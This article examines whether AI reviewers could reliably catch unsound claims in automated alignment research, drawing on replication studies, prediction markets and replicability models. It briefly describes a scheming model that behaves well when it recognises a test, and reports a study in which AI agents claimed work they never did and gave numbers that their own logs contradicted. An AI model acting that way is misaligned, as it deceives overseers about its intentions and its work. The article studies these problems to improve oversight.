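# Can AI Reviewers Flag Unsound Research Claims Reliably Enough for Automated Alignment Research?

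## What makes a research claim unsound, and how a reviewer is scored

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems behave as people intend. Researchers devise training methods, build tests for deception and other misconduct, and examine the inner workings of models for problems that behavioural tests would miss. AI systems now do part of this work. If they come to write thousands of alignment papers, there may be too few human experts to check them all for conclusions that do not follow from the evidence. One proposal is to have other AI systems review the papers. Whether that would work depends on what such a reviewer should catch and what counts as catching it reliably.

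In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) distinguishes empirical research, which designs and runs experiments; conceptual research, which works out what developers should aim for and how to measure it; and direct alignment work, which makes a particular system better behaved, for instance by auditing its training data. Experiments suit current AI agents best. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), the company's model Claude searched the literature, proposed training methods and tested them on ten categories of alignment failure. For each category, it found a method that improved the benchmark scores without degrading the trained model's capabilities. Cotton-Barratt considers conceptual work harder to automate because it offers no verifiable signal of progress.

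In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) outline the plan that this work might serve. Each generation of AI agents works with human researchers to study how to align the next. The programme ends in an overall safety assessment, which uses many research results to estimate the probability that the new system is safe in a stated respect. Bowkis and colleagues consider the probability that the system does not scheme, or covertly pursue a hidden objective. A mistaken paper that nobody catches can therefore help put a dangerous system into use.

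Human checking is already under strain, in alignment and elsewhere. The preprint server arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about twice as many as in September 2024, which generated almost 9,000 support tickets for its staff and moderators. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) announced a new, temporary limit on how often authors may submit while arXiv improves its moderation tools. The peer-reviewed Alignment Journal pays its reviewers and adds a bonus for early reports. This may get more reviewing out of a small field, but it does not increase the number of people in it.

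### Unsound and false

A research claim is unsound when its own evidence and reasoning do not support it, even if the claim is true. Suppose an AI agent writes a test for scheming and saves it as `scheming_test.py`, a name that the model under test can see. Bowkis and colleagues give this as an example of a mistake that a human researcher would be unlikely to make. The model behaves well, and the agent concludes that the model does not scheme. That conclusion may be true, but it is still unsound, because a scheming model that recognised the test would have behaved just as well.

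A careful claim can also be false. If a hundred teams test a drug that does nothing, in well-run randomised trials with the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, about five will find an effect by chance. Each of those five, knowing only its own trial, has fair grounds for its claim if it states the uncertainty, so a reviewer would be right to pass all five papers.

Truth is an awkward standard for scoring reviewers because it often isn't known until long after the review. The New York Times (2026) describes two cases. In 1953 the geochemist Clair Patterson put the age of the Earth at 4.5 billion years, and the figure survived able critics' attempts to refute it. Archaeologists dated an ancient camp at Monte Verde in Chile, discovered in 1976, to about 14,500 years ago. Almost fifty years passed before an independent team repeated the work, and in March 2026 that team arrived at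 a date between 4,200 and 8,200 years ago, which the original team disputes. A reviewer of the first Monte Verde study could have judged whether the samples and methods supported the date, but nobody could have scored that judgment against the true date then, or could do so with confidence now.

The Center for Open Science, a non-profit that studies and promotes research practices, similarly distinguishes credibility from truth. Its *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* (2025) defines credibility as the confidence warranted by a study's methods, precision, control of bias, and fit between claims and evidence, and states that the words credible and trustworthy "are not synonyms of true".

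### Reproducible, robust and replicable

Researchers can go beyond reading a paper and repeat the work. A finding is reproducible if the same analysis of the same data gives the reported result. It is robust if other reasonable analyses of the same data give a similar result, and replicable if testing the same question on new data gives a similar result.

A claim can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, a team might report that a new training method halves the rate at which a model lies, measured on 200 questions. The result is reproducible if anyone who runs the team's code on the saved answers gets the same figure. But it is not robust if the effect disappears when an analyst counts evasive answers as lies, which is an equally sensible choice. A result can also replicate without being reproducible. A bug in the team's code might prevent anyone from regenerating the published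 figure, while a new experiment with different questions still shows that lying fell by about half.

A claim can pass all three tests and still be unsound. Someone could rerun `scheming_test.py`, analyse the output differently, then write new questions and save them under the same file name. A scheming model would behave well every time, so the conclusion would have no more support than it had at the start.

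Much of the evidence on how often published claims replicate comes from SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), a programme in the social and behavioural sciences that involved 865 researchers and was funded by DARPA, the US defence department's research agency. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) attempted to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. They used the original materials where they could, had their plans reviewed in advance, and collected enough data that the median replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect of the size first reported. They found a statistically significant result with the original pattern for 151 claims (55%). When they weighted the claims so that each paper counted once, 49% of the papers replicated. Most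 of the others showed no significant effect, and about one paper in ten showed a significant effect with an opposing pattern.

The effects were also smaller in the replications, where the median correlation between the quantities under study was 0.10, down from 0.25 in the original papers. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that the two quantities have in common, and for the typical finding that share fell from about 6% to 1%. Some decline was inevitable because the team selected only positive results, and any such selection includes some inflated by luck.

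The replication success rate depends heavily on how success is defined. Tyner and colleagues applied thirteen measures and got rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. The lowest comes from counting a replication as successful if the original effect lies inside the replication's confidence interval. The highest comes from pooling the old data with the new, which counts the original result as evidence in its own favour. The team also cautions against treating any single outcome as conclusive, because a replication can fail through chance or an unnoticed difference in setting, and it can succeed because both studies share a confound or a faulty measure. The 49% is therefore not the share of papers that are sound.

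*Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences* (Abatayo et al., 2026) found little tendency in the SCORE data for papers that do well on one test to do well on the others, so a cheap test may not be able to stand in for an expensive one. The three correlations among reproducibility, robustness and replicability were 0.30, −0.04 and −0.23. The correlation between robustness and reproducibility is probably inaccurate, because a paper's success in the reproduction test partly decided whether it went on to the robustness test. Education papers had the highest replication rate of any discipline, 63%, and the lowest reproduction rate, 25%. Economics papers were close to the reverse, with 43% and 70%. These groups are small (thirteen education papers went through replication, and the interval around the 63% runs from 32% to 86%), so the ranking of disciplines deserves little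 weight. The weak relation among the tests overall is harder to dismiss. Other possible signs of credibility also correlated weakly with the measures of repeatability, with a median of 0.08, ignoring sign.

Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that SCORE's reproduction tests succeeded at least approximately for 74% of papers, but passing them is weak evidence that a paper will replicate. Similarly, a reviewer that predicts replications well has not shown that it can find coding errors, let alone conclusions that the experiment doesn't support.

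### Forecasting, reading and redoing

Talk of AI systems "checking" research often runs together three jobs that call for different skills and leave behind different kinds of evidence.

Forecasting means giving a probability that a claim will pass some later test, such as a replication. A forecaster can do this well without understanding what is wrong with any paper, for example by giving lower probabilities to claims with small samples or surprising results. The SCORE programme tried to automate forecasting. Brian Nosek, the director of the Center for Open Science, told Brown (2026), in *A More Mature Approach to Credibility Is Needed to Build Trust in Science*, that the motive was that replications take a lot of time and money, and valid automated indicators could at least direct attention to where it is most useful. The programme's human forecasters did reasonably well, but its algorithms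 did not do so consistently.

Reading means finding a specific flaw in the paper or its accompanying code and data. It produces an objection that someone else can verify, such as that the control group differs from the treated group in more than the treatment. The objection can be correct even if the claim later replicates.

Redoing the work means rerunning the analysis, collecting new data or working through a proof again. It usually takes the most resources, and others score forecasts against its results. It also repeats any flaw in the design it reuses.

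In the case of `scheming_test.py`, a forecaster who expects the result to replicate will be right, and a team that reruns the test will confirm it. A reader will find the flaw only by noticing the file name and thinking about what it gives away. Catching invented results takes a different skill, checking whether the reported work was done and the numbers are real. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked nine AI agents to write fifteen follow-up papers each, on open problems proposed by scientists, most of them from US national laboratories. Of the 135 papers, 114 failed an integrity check, most often because the agent reported work it had never done or numbers that its own records contradicted. The grader could compare the text with the agents' code and execution logs. A reader with only the finished paper would have had much less to go on, because plausible invented numbers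 look like real ones.

### Scoring verdicts and probabilities

A reviewer that either flags a paper or passes it is scored on two rates. The detection rate is the share of unsound claims that it flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound claims that it flags. Both rates are needed because a reviewer could detect every unsound claim by flagging everything, or avoid all false alarms by flagging nothing.

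Forecasters give probabilities, which need different scores. The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a forecaster ranks a random replicable claim above a random non-replicable one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose a forecaster assigns 80% and 50% to two claims that later replicate, and 60% and 30% to two that do not. There are four pairs of one claim that replicates and one that does not. The forecaster ranks three of them correctly and one incorrectly (50% against 60%), so the AUC is 0.75.

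AUC depends only on the order of the forecast probabilities. If the same forecaster halved every number, the AUC would stay the same, although the forecasts would now be far too low. The Brier score would change, because it is the mean squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes, where a replication counts as 1 and a failure as 0. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The original four forecasts differ from the outcomes by 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.3, which gives a Brier score of 0.185. The halved forecasts score 0.259, slightly worse than always answering 50%.

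To see where a Brier score comes from, one can sort the forecasts into groups that share the same probability and split the score into parts:

Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + calibration error

Uncertainty depends only on the claims. If a share p of them replicates, uncertainty is p × (1 − p), which is largest when p is one half. Resolution measures how far the forecaster has separated the claims. It is the squared difference between each group's actual replication rate and the overall rate, averaged over all the claims. Calibration error is the squared difference between each group's stated probability and its actual replication rate, averaged in the same way.

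Suppose a forecaster gives 80% to fifty claims, of which 35 replicate, and 20% to another fifty, of which 15 replicate. Half the claims replicate overall, so uncertainty is 0.25. The two groups' actual rates, 70% and 30%, each differ from the overall rate by 0.2, so resolution is 0.2², or 0.04. The stated probabilities each differ from the actual rates by 0.1, so calibration error is 0.1², or 0.01. The Brier score is 0.25 − 0.04 + 0.01, or 0.22. This forecaster can tell better claims from worse ones but is somewhat overconfident, which is often easier to correct than poor resolution.

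The uncertainty term makes Brier scores hard to compare across fields. Where only 10% of claims replicate, a forecaster who answers 10% every time scores 0.09, which looks much better than 0.22. Yet that forecaster has no resolution, because giving every claim the same probability does not distinguish the claims that replicate from those that don't. Plain accuracy has the same defect, since a reviewer that passes every paper is right 90% of the time where 10% of papers are unsound.

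### What a flag is worth

Someone who has to act on a reviewer's verdicts wants to know how likely a flagged paper is to be unsound, and how many unsound papers remain among those that passed. Both depend on the reviewer's detection and false-alarm rates and on the base rate, which is the share of unsound claims in the body of work before any review.

Suppose a reviewer with a detection rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 10% checks 1,000 papers. If half of the papers are unsound, the reviewer catches 350 of the 500 unsound ones and wrongly flags 50 of the 500 sound ones, so 87.5% of its 400 flags are right. Of the 600 papers it passes, 150, or a quarter, are unsound. If only 100 of the 1,000 papers are unsound, the reviewer catches 70 of them and wrongly flags 90 sound ones. Most of its flags are then wrong, but only 30 of the 840 papers it passes are unsound. The table also includes a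 third base rate, 84.4%, which is the share of papers that failed the integrity check of Lee and colleagues.

| Base rate | Unsound papers caught | Unsound papers missed | False alarms | Sound papers passed | Flags that are right | Passed papers that are unsound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70 | 30 | 90 | 810 | 44% | 3.6% |
| 50% | 350 | 150 | 50 | 450 | 87.5% | 25% |
| 84.4% | 591 | 253 | 16 | 140 | 97% | 64% |

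In the last row, nearly every flag is correct, yet most of the papers that pass are still unsound. The base rate is only a rough stand-in for the share of unsound papers, because a mismatch between paper and code fails the integrity check even if the main conclusion survives, while an honest report of a badly designed experiment can pass. The rate also varied enormously between agents. Six of the nine failed on all fifteen of their papers, whereas GPT-6-Astra failed on four. GPT-6-Astra also did the grading, which is a reason to treat its own result with some care.

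An overseer who knows both of the reviewer's rates can estimate the base rate from the flags alone. The overseer subtracts the false-alarm rate from the share of papers flagged, then divides the result by the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. In the example, 400 flags in 1,000 papers give (0.4 − 0.1) / (0.7 − 0.1) = 50%, which matches the true base rate. The two rates are hard to know because measuring them requires a sample of similar papers whose soundness someone has established by other means, and rates from one kind of paper may not carry over to another. Such a sample may not exist for alignment research. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research at a given moment could be mostly correct or mostly incorrect, and that researchers may be unable to tell which.

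Knowing the base rate is not enough to decide whether to use the reviewer, because misses and false alarms do different amounts of harm. At a base rate of 10%, 810 sound papers and 30 unsound ones pass, or 27 sound papers for each unsound one. Relying on the papers that pass is worthwhile as long as an unsound paper does less harm than 27 sound papers do good. If it does more, it would be better to rely on none of them. At a base rate of 50%, only three sound papers pass for each unsound one.

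For a paper about a minor training technique, a miss may waste a few weeks until another team finds that the technique does not work. A miss in an overall safety assessment could be more serious. Bowkis and colleagues point out that an overly optimistic assessment could lead developers to deploy a misaligned system before anyone finds the error. If 3.6% of the papers a reviewer passes are unsound, the reviewer might be good enough for the first case and nowhere near good enough for the second. Calling a reviewer "reliable" is therefore meaningless without stating the base rate and how much harm a miss could do.

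## How well groups of experts predict which findings will replicate

Forecasting is the easiest kind of checking to score, because forecasts can be compared with the results of large replication projects. For more than a decade, researchers have asked groups of people which published findings will replicate. In some groups the members bet against one another, and in others they discuss each paper and then estimate how likely it is to replicate.

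### Betting on a replication

In a prediction market, traders buy and sell a contract that pays one token if a finding replicates and nothing otherwise. Someone who gives the finding a 70% chance of replicating should buy below 0.70 tokens and sell above it. The final price therefore serves as the group's estimate of the probability that the finding will replicate.

In a small market, a buyer may find nobody who wants to sell. The markets that Gordon, Viganola and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting replicability*, analysed got round this with an automated market maker, a program that always offers to trade and sets its price by a formula called the logarithmic market scoring rule. Let q be the number of contracts the program has sold, minus those it has bought back. Then

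price = e^(q/b) / (e^(q/b) + 1)

and a trade costs whatever it adds to b × ln(e^(q/b) + 1). The organisers choose b, which sets how many contracts it takes to move the price.

Suppose b is 100 and nobody has traded yet, so the price is 0.50. A trader who believes the finding has a 70% chance of replicating buys 84.7 contracts, which raises the price to 0.70. The purchase costs 51.1 tokens, or about 0.60 per contract, because the price rises as the trader buys. If the finding replicates, the contracts pay 84.7 tokens and the trader gains 33.6. If it doesn't, the trader loses the 51.1 tokens.

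The trader expects that purchase to earn 8.2 tokens on average (70% of the gain minus 30% of the loss). Stopping at a price of 0.60 would reduce the expected profit to 6.1 tokens, and continuing to 0.80 would reduce it to 5.4. Traders therefore expect to earn the most by moving the price exactly to the probability they believe. The organisers cover traders' combined net winnings, which in this example cannot exceed 69 tokens per market.

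Real traders may stop early because they are cautious or short of tokens, so the price only approximates a probability. They also have to consider how likely the replication is to detect a real effect. The psychologist Marcus Munafò (2025), who traded in an early market, gives an example in an article also called *Predicting replicability*. If a replication has only an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, a price of 0.90 is too high even for someone who is sure the effect exists.

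### Estimating, discussing and estimating again

The repliCATS project (Collaborative Assessments for Trustworthy Science), led from the University of Melbourne, has people talk to one another instead of trading. *Predicting reliability through structured expert elicitation* (Fraser, Bush and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure, which usually involves four to seven people and a facilitator.

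Each member first reads the claim and the paper alone, then gives a lower bound, an upper bound and a best estimate for the probability that the claim will replicate, with written reasons. The bounds are meant to make people consider how they might be wrong. The group then sees everyone's estimates and reasons and discusses them. Afterwards, the members privately estimate again, and a formula combines these second estimates. *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* (Wintle, Smith and colleagues, 2023) studied a workshop in which the private reading and the discussion took about fifteen minutes each.

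Group members don't have to agree, which limits the influence of the most forceful one. The formula that combines their judgments may be a simple average, or it may give more weight to people who show signs of being good forecasters, such as giving a wide range of reasons or being willing to change their minds. Some versions also use the paper's sample size and effect size. Unlike a market, the procedure leaves a written record of why people doubted a claim.

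### The first 103 findings

*Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research* (Dreber et al., 2015) reports the first replication markets in psychology, which accompanied a project that tried to replicate findings from three psychology journals. Prices were on the correct side of 50% for 71% of the findings, compared with 58% for the traders' average answers in a survey beforehand.

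Those rates look less impressive when compared with always predicting that a finding won't replicate. Gordon and colleagues' pooled data include 40 of these findings, of which only 15 replicated. Always predicting failure would have been correct for 25 of them, compared with 28 for the markets and 23 for the survey.

Gordon and colleagues combined this study with three later ones, in psychology, economics and social science, for a total of 103 findings. The trivial strategy does worse on this larger set, since about half of the findings replicated. The markets correctly predicted 75 of the 103 outcomes (73%) and the surveys 68 (66%), a gap that chance could easily explain. But the markets had a significantly smaller average error, mainly because their probabilities were further from 50%.

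Both methods were too optimistic. The average market price was 0.63 and the average survey answer was 0.61, while the actual replication rate was 0.49. As a result, market prices predicted failure (below 0.50) for only 31 findings, 28 of which failed to replicate. About a third of the findings with higher prices also failed. Gordon and colleagues suggest that some of these failures may have been due to the replications themselves, because two of the four projects had limited power to detect effects smaller than the original ones.

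They also report a much simpler predictor, the p-value of the original finding. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect, so a smaller one is usually stronger evidence. Of the findings with an original p-value of 0.005 or less, 74% replicated, compared with 28% of the rest. These rates imply that predicting failure whenever the p-value exceeded 0.005, and success otherwise, would have been correct for 75 of the 103 findings, as many as the markets got right.

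| Method | Correct predictions (of 103) | Failed replications predicted (of 53) | Successful replications wrongly predicted to fail (of 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market price below 0.50 | 75 | 28 (53%) | 3 (6%) |
| Average survey answer below 0.50 | 68 | 20 (38%) | 2 (4%) |
| Original p-value above 0.005 | 75 | 41 (77%) | 16 (32%) |

The rule catches more of the failures but also raises many more false alarms. Market prices still predicted the outcomes better, with a correlation of 0.58, compared with 0.46 for the two p-value categories. But a reader could have achieved much of what the traders did by looking only at the p-value in the paper.

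### Forecasts for 3,000 papers

The SCORE programme applied both methods on a far larger scale. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers* (Mody et al., 2026) reports two independent teams' forecasts for 3,000 papers. Replication Markets used paid surveys and prediction markets, and repliCATS used its discussion groups. Only 37 high-powered replications were available to check the forecasts against.

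| Team | Median AUC (range) | Median accuracy (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Replication Markets | 0.76 (0.72–0.82) | 73% (68–76%) |
| repliCATS | 0.76 (0.68–0.81) | 68% (59–78%) |

The accuracy figures differ by only about two papers, roughly 27 correct out of 37 against 25.

The Center for Open Science gave higher figures in its press release, 76% and 78%, which it described as success rates "by best performing metric". These match the upper ends of the accuracy ranges for the markets (76%) and repliCATS (78%), although the release lists the methods in the opposite order. The *repliCATS-SCORE* dataset contains group forecasts calculated in 38 different ways. With so many versions tested on 37 papers, the best result is probably partly due to luck, so the medians are a better guide to how the methods would do on new papers.

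The ranges in the table understate the uncertainty because they are not confidence intervals. A standard 95% interval for accuracy runs from about 57% to 85% for 27 correct out of 37, and from about 51% to 80% for 25 correct. If about half of the 37 papers replicated, the interval around an AUC of 0.76 runs from roughly 0.60 to 0.92. The forecasters could therefore be very good or only a little better than guessing, and the results are too imprecise to show which method is better.

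The 37 papers may also be unrepresentative. Tyner and colleagues chose papers at random for SCORE to replicate, but which of them it replicated depended on cost, feasibility and whether a suitable team was available. The New York Times reported that SCORE's experts were right about three-quarters of the time over 132 replications. A sample that large would narrow the interval considerably, but the newspaper did not specify which forecasts the figure covered.

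Abatayo and colleagues report less encouraging results from the programme. The median correlation between predictions and replication outcomes was only 0.23, with individual values from −0.10 to 0.47. These figures include machine forecasts as well as human ones, so the humans alone may have done better.

The repliCATS method had looked much stronger in an earlier trial. Five groups of five people assessed 25 claims from past replication projects, and their combined forecasts reached 84% accuracy and an AUC of 0.94. However, the outcomes were already public, and most of the participants were psychology researchers attending a conference on improving psychological science. The organisers left out ten claims that had been in the news and asked people to stay out of the discussion if they knew an answer. Fraser and colleagues still expected that some participants had recognised results, and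 advise caution about the 84% figure. This problem is worse for AI reviewers, because a language model may have read the replication reports during training.

### Classic experiments and pandemic preprints

*Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola et al., 2026) ran prediction markets and a survey on well-known experiments in social psychology and decision-making that students at the University of Hong Kong were repeating. Sixteen of the 28 replicated. The markets and the survey each predicted 18 outcomes correctly, two more than someone who predicted success every time.

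The market prices had a correlation of 0.43 with the outcomes. The survey answers had a correlation of 0.26, with an interval that includes zero. The Brier scores, where lower is better, were 0.22 for the market and 0.24 for the survey. Forecasting the actual success rate of 57% for every study would have scored 0.245, so the survey did barely better than the overall rate alone. However, the forecasters did not know that rate in advance and had to estimate it too. The analysis was not preregistered, and success in eight of the studies depended on several statistical tests at once, which complicated the forecasts.

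Marcoci and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints*, asked whether experience helps people predict replication. Groups of undergraduates and groups of more experienced participants, mostly graduate students and early-career researchers, used the repliCATS procedure to assess 100 claims from early pandemic research. The experienced participants had published eight papers each on average, compared with almost none for the undergraduates, and scored nearly twice as well on a quiz about statistics and research methods.

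For the 29 claims with high-powered replications, the beginners' final estimates were on the correct side of 50% for 69% of claims, and the experienced participants' for 61%. Always predicting success would have been right for 66%, since 19 of the claims replicated. The two groups barely differed on a more sensitive measure, how far their probabilities were from the outcomes. Both groups' forecasts correlated only weakly with the outcomes, at 0.18 and 0.25, and with so few claims neither correlation is distinguishable from zero.

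This is only weak evidence that expertise is useless, because hardly anyone could be an expert on all the claims, which ranged from humour in the Italian lockdown to the severity of COVID-19 among older Mexican adults. Knowing the subject might help more than general experience of judging research. The study does suggest that a few years of research training are not enough to make someone better at predicting whether unfamiliar work will replicate.

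A separate team ran a prediction market on the same 100 claims. The final prices correlated more strongly with the experienced participants' forecasts (0.68) than with the beginners' (0.35). The experienced participants' forecasts matched the market prices far more closely than they matched the outcomes, though only 29 claims had outcomes. One explanation is that researchers learn to look for the same signs, whether or not those signs are informative for a given set of papers.

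### What the forecasters go by

Wintle and colleagues analysed the reasons given by the 25 participants in the early repliCATS trial. The more accurate forecasters mentioned effect size and the field's reputation more often and gave a wider range of reasons. Participants who knew more statistics also did somewhat better. The sample is small, and Wintle and colleagues treat the analysis as exploratory, but Munafò recalls using the same two cues as a trader.

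Plausibility is another cue, and people can judge it without reading the paper. Marcoci and colleagues describe an experiment in which 233 people without a doctorate in psychology judged whether 27 findings would replicate. Those who saw only a short description were right 59% of the time. Those who also saw a measure of how strongly the original data supported the claim, with an explanation of how to interpret it, were right 67% of the time, about as often as the researchers in the pooled surveys.

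A field's reputation can be a poor guide to whether its findings replicate. When SCORE began, forecasters expected economics to replicate best, at 58%, and psychology and education worst, at 42% each. In the replications, education findings held up more often than economics findings. That reversal could easily be due to chance, but it gives no reason to mark a paper down for being in education.

These cues describe a type of study. Suppose that 30% of surprising findings with small samples and p-values just under 0.05 replicate. A forecaster who gives each such finding a 30% chance will be well calibrated and will correctly rank these findings below types that replicate more often. The forecaster can do this without finding anything wrong with a particular study, but cannot tell which 30% of the findings will replicate.

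Several of the results fit this account. The p-value rule was right as often as the markets, the undergraduates predicted about as well as the researchers, and people who had seen only a description still did better than chance. Market prices also became more accurate quickly, with 65% of the reduction in error in Gordon and colleagues' data coming in the first hour of trading. This suggests that the traders already had most of the information they would use when trading began, though they had also considered the papers earlier for the survey.

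Forecasters may still find specific flaws. The repliCATS groups read the papers and discussed them, and Fraser and colleagues point out that the groups' written reasons can cover things the probability doesn't, such as whether an experiment was a good test of its hypothesis. The written reasons could therefore be more useful to a reviewer than the forecasts, but a high AUC for the forecasts is not evidence that the reasons are correct.

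Forecasters also do badly in some settings where the usual cues may not apply. Marcoci and colleagues cite a study of 22 tests of whether established social theories held in new contexts, in which both markets and surveys were right only half the time. In another study, experts predicted whether replications of five cancer experiments on mice would find a significant effect. None of the experiments replicated, and the experts were right only 30% of the time. Five experiments is a very small sample, but the experts were highly qualified, averaging about 90 papers each.

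### Deciding what to check first

A forecast can help a team decide which papers to replicate first even if it does not identify a flaw. Suppose a team could repeat only 31 of the 103 findings in the pooled data and wanted to catch as many failures as possible. Choosing at random would catch about 16 failures, while choosing the 31 findings with market prices below 0.50 would catch 28.

However, catching failures may not be the best aim. If forecasters are confident that a finding will fail, and have usually been right, we learn little from another failed replication. Marcoci and colleagues argue that replications are most useful when the outcome is uncertain and the claim could influence research or policy. By that standard, the first papers to check are important ones with a forecast near 50%. The forecasts help identify these papers, even though they don't show whether the findings will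 replicate.

Using a forecast to skip checking a paper is much riskier. About half of the 103 findings failed to replicate, as did about 35% of those with prices of 0.50 or more. Chandrashekar and colleagues conclude that forecasts should complement replications rather than replace them.

Even for setting priorities, the crowd has to justify the time it takes. Most papers already report a p-value, whereas a repliCATS workshop group needed up to half an hour per claim, or about two and a half person-hours for a group of five. The project took 18 months to assess its first 3,000 claims. SCORE used those assessments as a benchmark for software that might assess claims automatically.

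## How well algorithms predict which findings will replicate

A trained model can assess a claim in seconds, far less time than a repliCATS group needs. If its forecasts were as good as the group's, a journal or laboratory could run it on every paper. Early results, which came out before the SCORE programme's own, suggested that such models forecast nearly as well as the groups.

### Learning from a paper's statistics

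Altmejd, Dreber and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting the replicability of social science lab experiments*, collected 131 findings from four replication projects in psychology and economics. Fifty-six of the findings had replicated. For each finding, they recorded statistical features of the original study, such as its sample size, effect size and p-value, and descriptive features, such as the number of authors, the paper's length and its citation count. They had no theory about which features mattered and let an algorithm find the useful ones.

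A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, worked best. A decision tree sorts findings with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the sample is smaller than some cutoff, then whether the claim concerns an interaction between two variables rather than the effect of one. It predicts that a finding will replicate if most of the training findings that ended up on the same branch did. Each tree uses a random subset of the features, so the trees make different mistakes, and averaging cancels some of them out.

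On findings held out of training, the forest predicted about 70% of outcomes correctly, with an AUC of 0.77. Always predicting failure would have been correct 57% of the time. The forest correctly predicted 80% of the failures but also predicted failure for 44% of the findings that replicated. In Gordon and colleagues' data, the simple p-value rule correctly predicted 77% of failures and wrongly predicted failure for 32% of successes. The two sets of findings only partly overlap, so the comparison is rough, but it gives little sign that the forest improved on the rule. In their own data, however, Altmejd and colleagues found that a model using only the effect size and p-value was less accurate than the full model.

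They also registered predictions for 21 experiments from *Nature* and *Science* before anyone had repeated them. This is a stricter test because nobody could have adjusted the model to fit the results. The forest got 15 of the 21 right (71%), with an AUC of 0.73. However, its probabilities had an average error of 0.43, compared with 0.30 for a prediction market on the same experiments.

Because a replication can miss a real effect, Altmejd and colleagues suggest judging a model's accuracy against a ceiling of about 90%.

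One of the more useful features was whether a claim concerned an interaction, for example that a treatment works for women but not for men. Of the 41 interactions, 8 replicated, compared with 48 of the 90 other findings. Interactions usually take larger samples to detect, and researchers who find no overall effect sometimes look for an effect in part of their data.

### Learning from a paper's words

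In *Estimating the deep replicability of scientific findings using human and artificial intelligence*, Yang, Wu and Uzzi (2020) trained a model on the text of papers to predict which findings would replicate. Its accuracy on papers it had not seen ranged from 65% to 78%. In a conference summary, *The Replicability of Scientific Findings Using Human and Machine Intelligence*, Yang (2019) reports 96 studies for training and 317 for testing.

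The text predicted replication better than the reported statistics did. Uzzi told Kellogg Insight, in *How AI Can Help Researchers Navigate the "Replication Crisis"*, that the numbers in a paper were "basically uncorrelated with replication". That is hard to reconcile with other data. Altmejd and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.38 between p-values and replication outcomes, and in the pooled market studies, findings with small p-values replicated far more often than the rest.

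A model of this type has to turn words into numbers. One common method, TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), gives each word in a paper the weight

weight = occurrences in the paper × ln(number of papers / number of papers containing the word)

In a collection of 388 papers, a word that occurs in every paper has a weight of zero, since ln(1) is 0, while a word that occurs in only ten has a weight of about 3.7 per use. Another method, word2vec, assigns each word a list of numbers, so that words with similar neighbours get similar lists. A standard algorithm, such as a random forest, then searches these numbers for patterns that separate papers that replicated from those that did not.

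TF-IDF ignores word order, so "the treatment caused the improvement" and "the improvement caused the treatment" get identical weights. A model that uses only these weights cannot check whether a conclusion follows from an experiment, although it may learn that certain words are common in papers that fail to replicate.

### Scores for 14,000 papers

The same group then applied the approach to most of psychology in *A discipline-wide investigation of the replicability of Psychology papers* (Wu, Yang and Uzzi, 2023). They trained a model on 388 papers with known replication outcomes and used it to score more than 14,000 others published over two decades. They concluded that experiments replicate less often than other studies, that work by authors with more publications replicates more often, and that findings covered in the media are less likely to replicate. The University of Notre Dame, where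 Yang works, presented the model as a way to decide which studies to replicate first.

These conclusions are about the model's scores, since nobody had repeated most of the 14,000 studies. If papers on newsworthy topics use similar words to papers that failed to replicate, the model will give them low scores even if they would replicate.

Wu and colleagues removed p-values and sample sizes from the training text, but the model's scores still correlated with both (−0.42 for p-values and 0.31 for sample sizes). They took this as a sign that the model had picked up something relevant to replication. Mottelson and Kontogiorgos (2023), in *Replicating replicability modeling of psychology papers*, rebuilt the model and found that its scores were also related to writing style. Of 220 linguistic features, 75 correlated significantly with the scores, compared with about 11 expected by chance. Five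 remained significant after correction for the number of tests, including how often a paper names specific people, places or organisations. Style features can still help predict replication, but there is little reason to expect them to work the same way in another journal or field.

Mottelson and Kontogiorgos also found 37 duplicate entries among the 388 training papers, and three papers labelled both as replicated and as not replicated. Duplicates can inflate a model's test score, because the same paper may appear in both the training and test data. They seem to have done little harm here, since the model rebuilt without them, and with some changes to the method, had an AUC of 0.76, slightly above the original 0.74.

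Crockett and colleagues (2023) objected to the whole approach in *The limitations of machine learning models for predicting scientific replicability*, and some of them also set out the argument in AI Snake Oil's *ML is useful for many things, but not for predicting scientific replicability*. They consider 388 papers far too few to learn from, and point out that the 14,000 came from very different journals and subfields. They also expect authors to learn which features raise their scores. Altmejd and colleagues had raised the same worry about their own model, in which longer papers replicated less often. If authors shortened their papers to get better scores without improving the research, length would no longer help predict replication. Language models have strengthened this objection since 2023, because they can rewrite a paper in any style with almost no effort from the author.

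Wu, Yang and Uzzi (2023) defended the method's scientific value in *Reply to Crockett et al. and Mottelson and Kontogiorgos*. AI Snake Oil, a party to the dispute, complains that the reply avoided the substance. According to its account, Wu and colleagues relied on a test in which they trained the model on one subfield and applied it to another. That is the right kind of test, but it covers only differences within the training set. The critics point out that the papers in that set came mostly from prestigious journals and that someone had thought each one important enough to repeat.

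### Software that imitates experts

In a larger test, the SCORE programme, three teams built systems to assess claims automatically. Pennsylvania State University built Synthetic Markets, a prediction market whose traders were all software. The University of Southern California built MACROSCORE, and the company TwoSix Technologies built A+. Between them, the systems used features of the papers, networks of linked facts and the structure of the papers' arguments.

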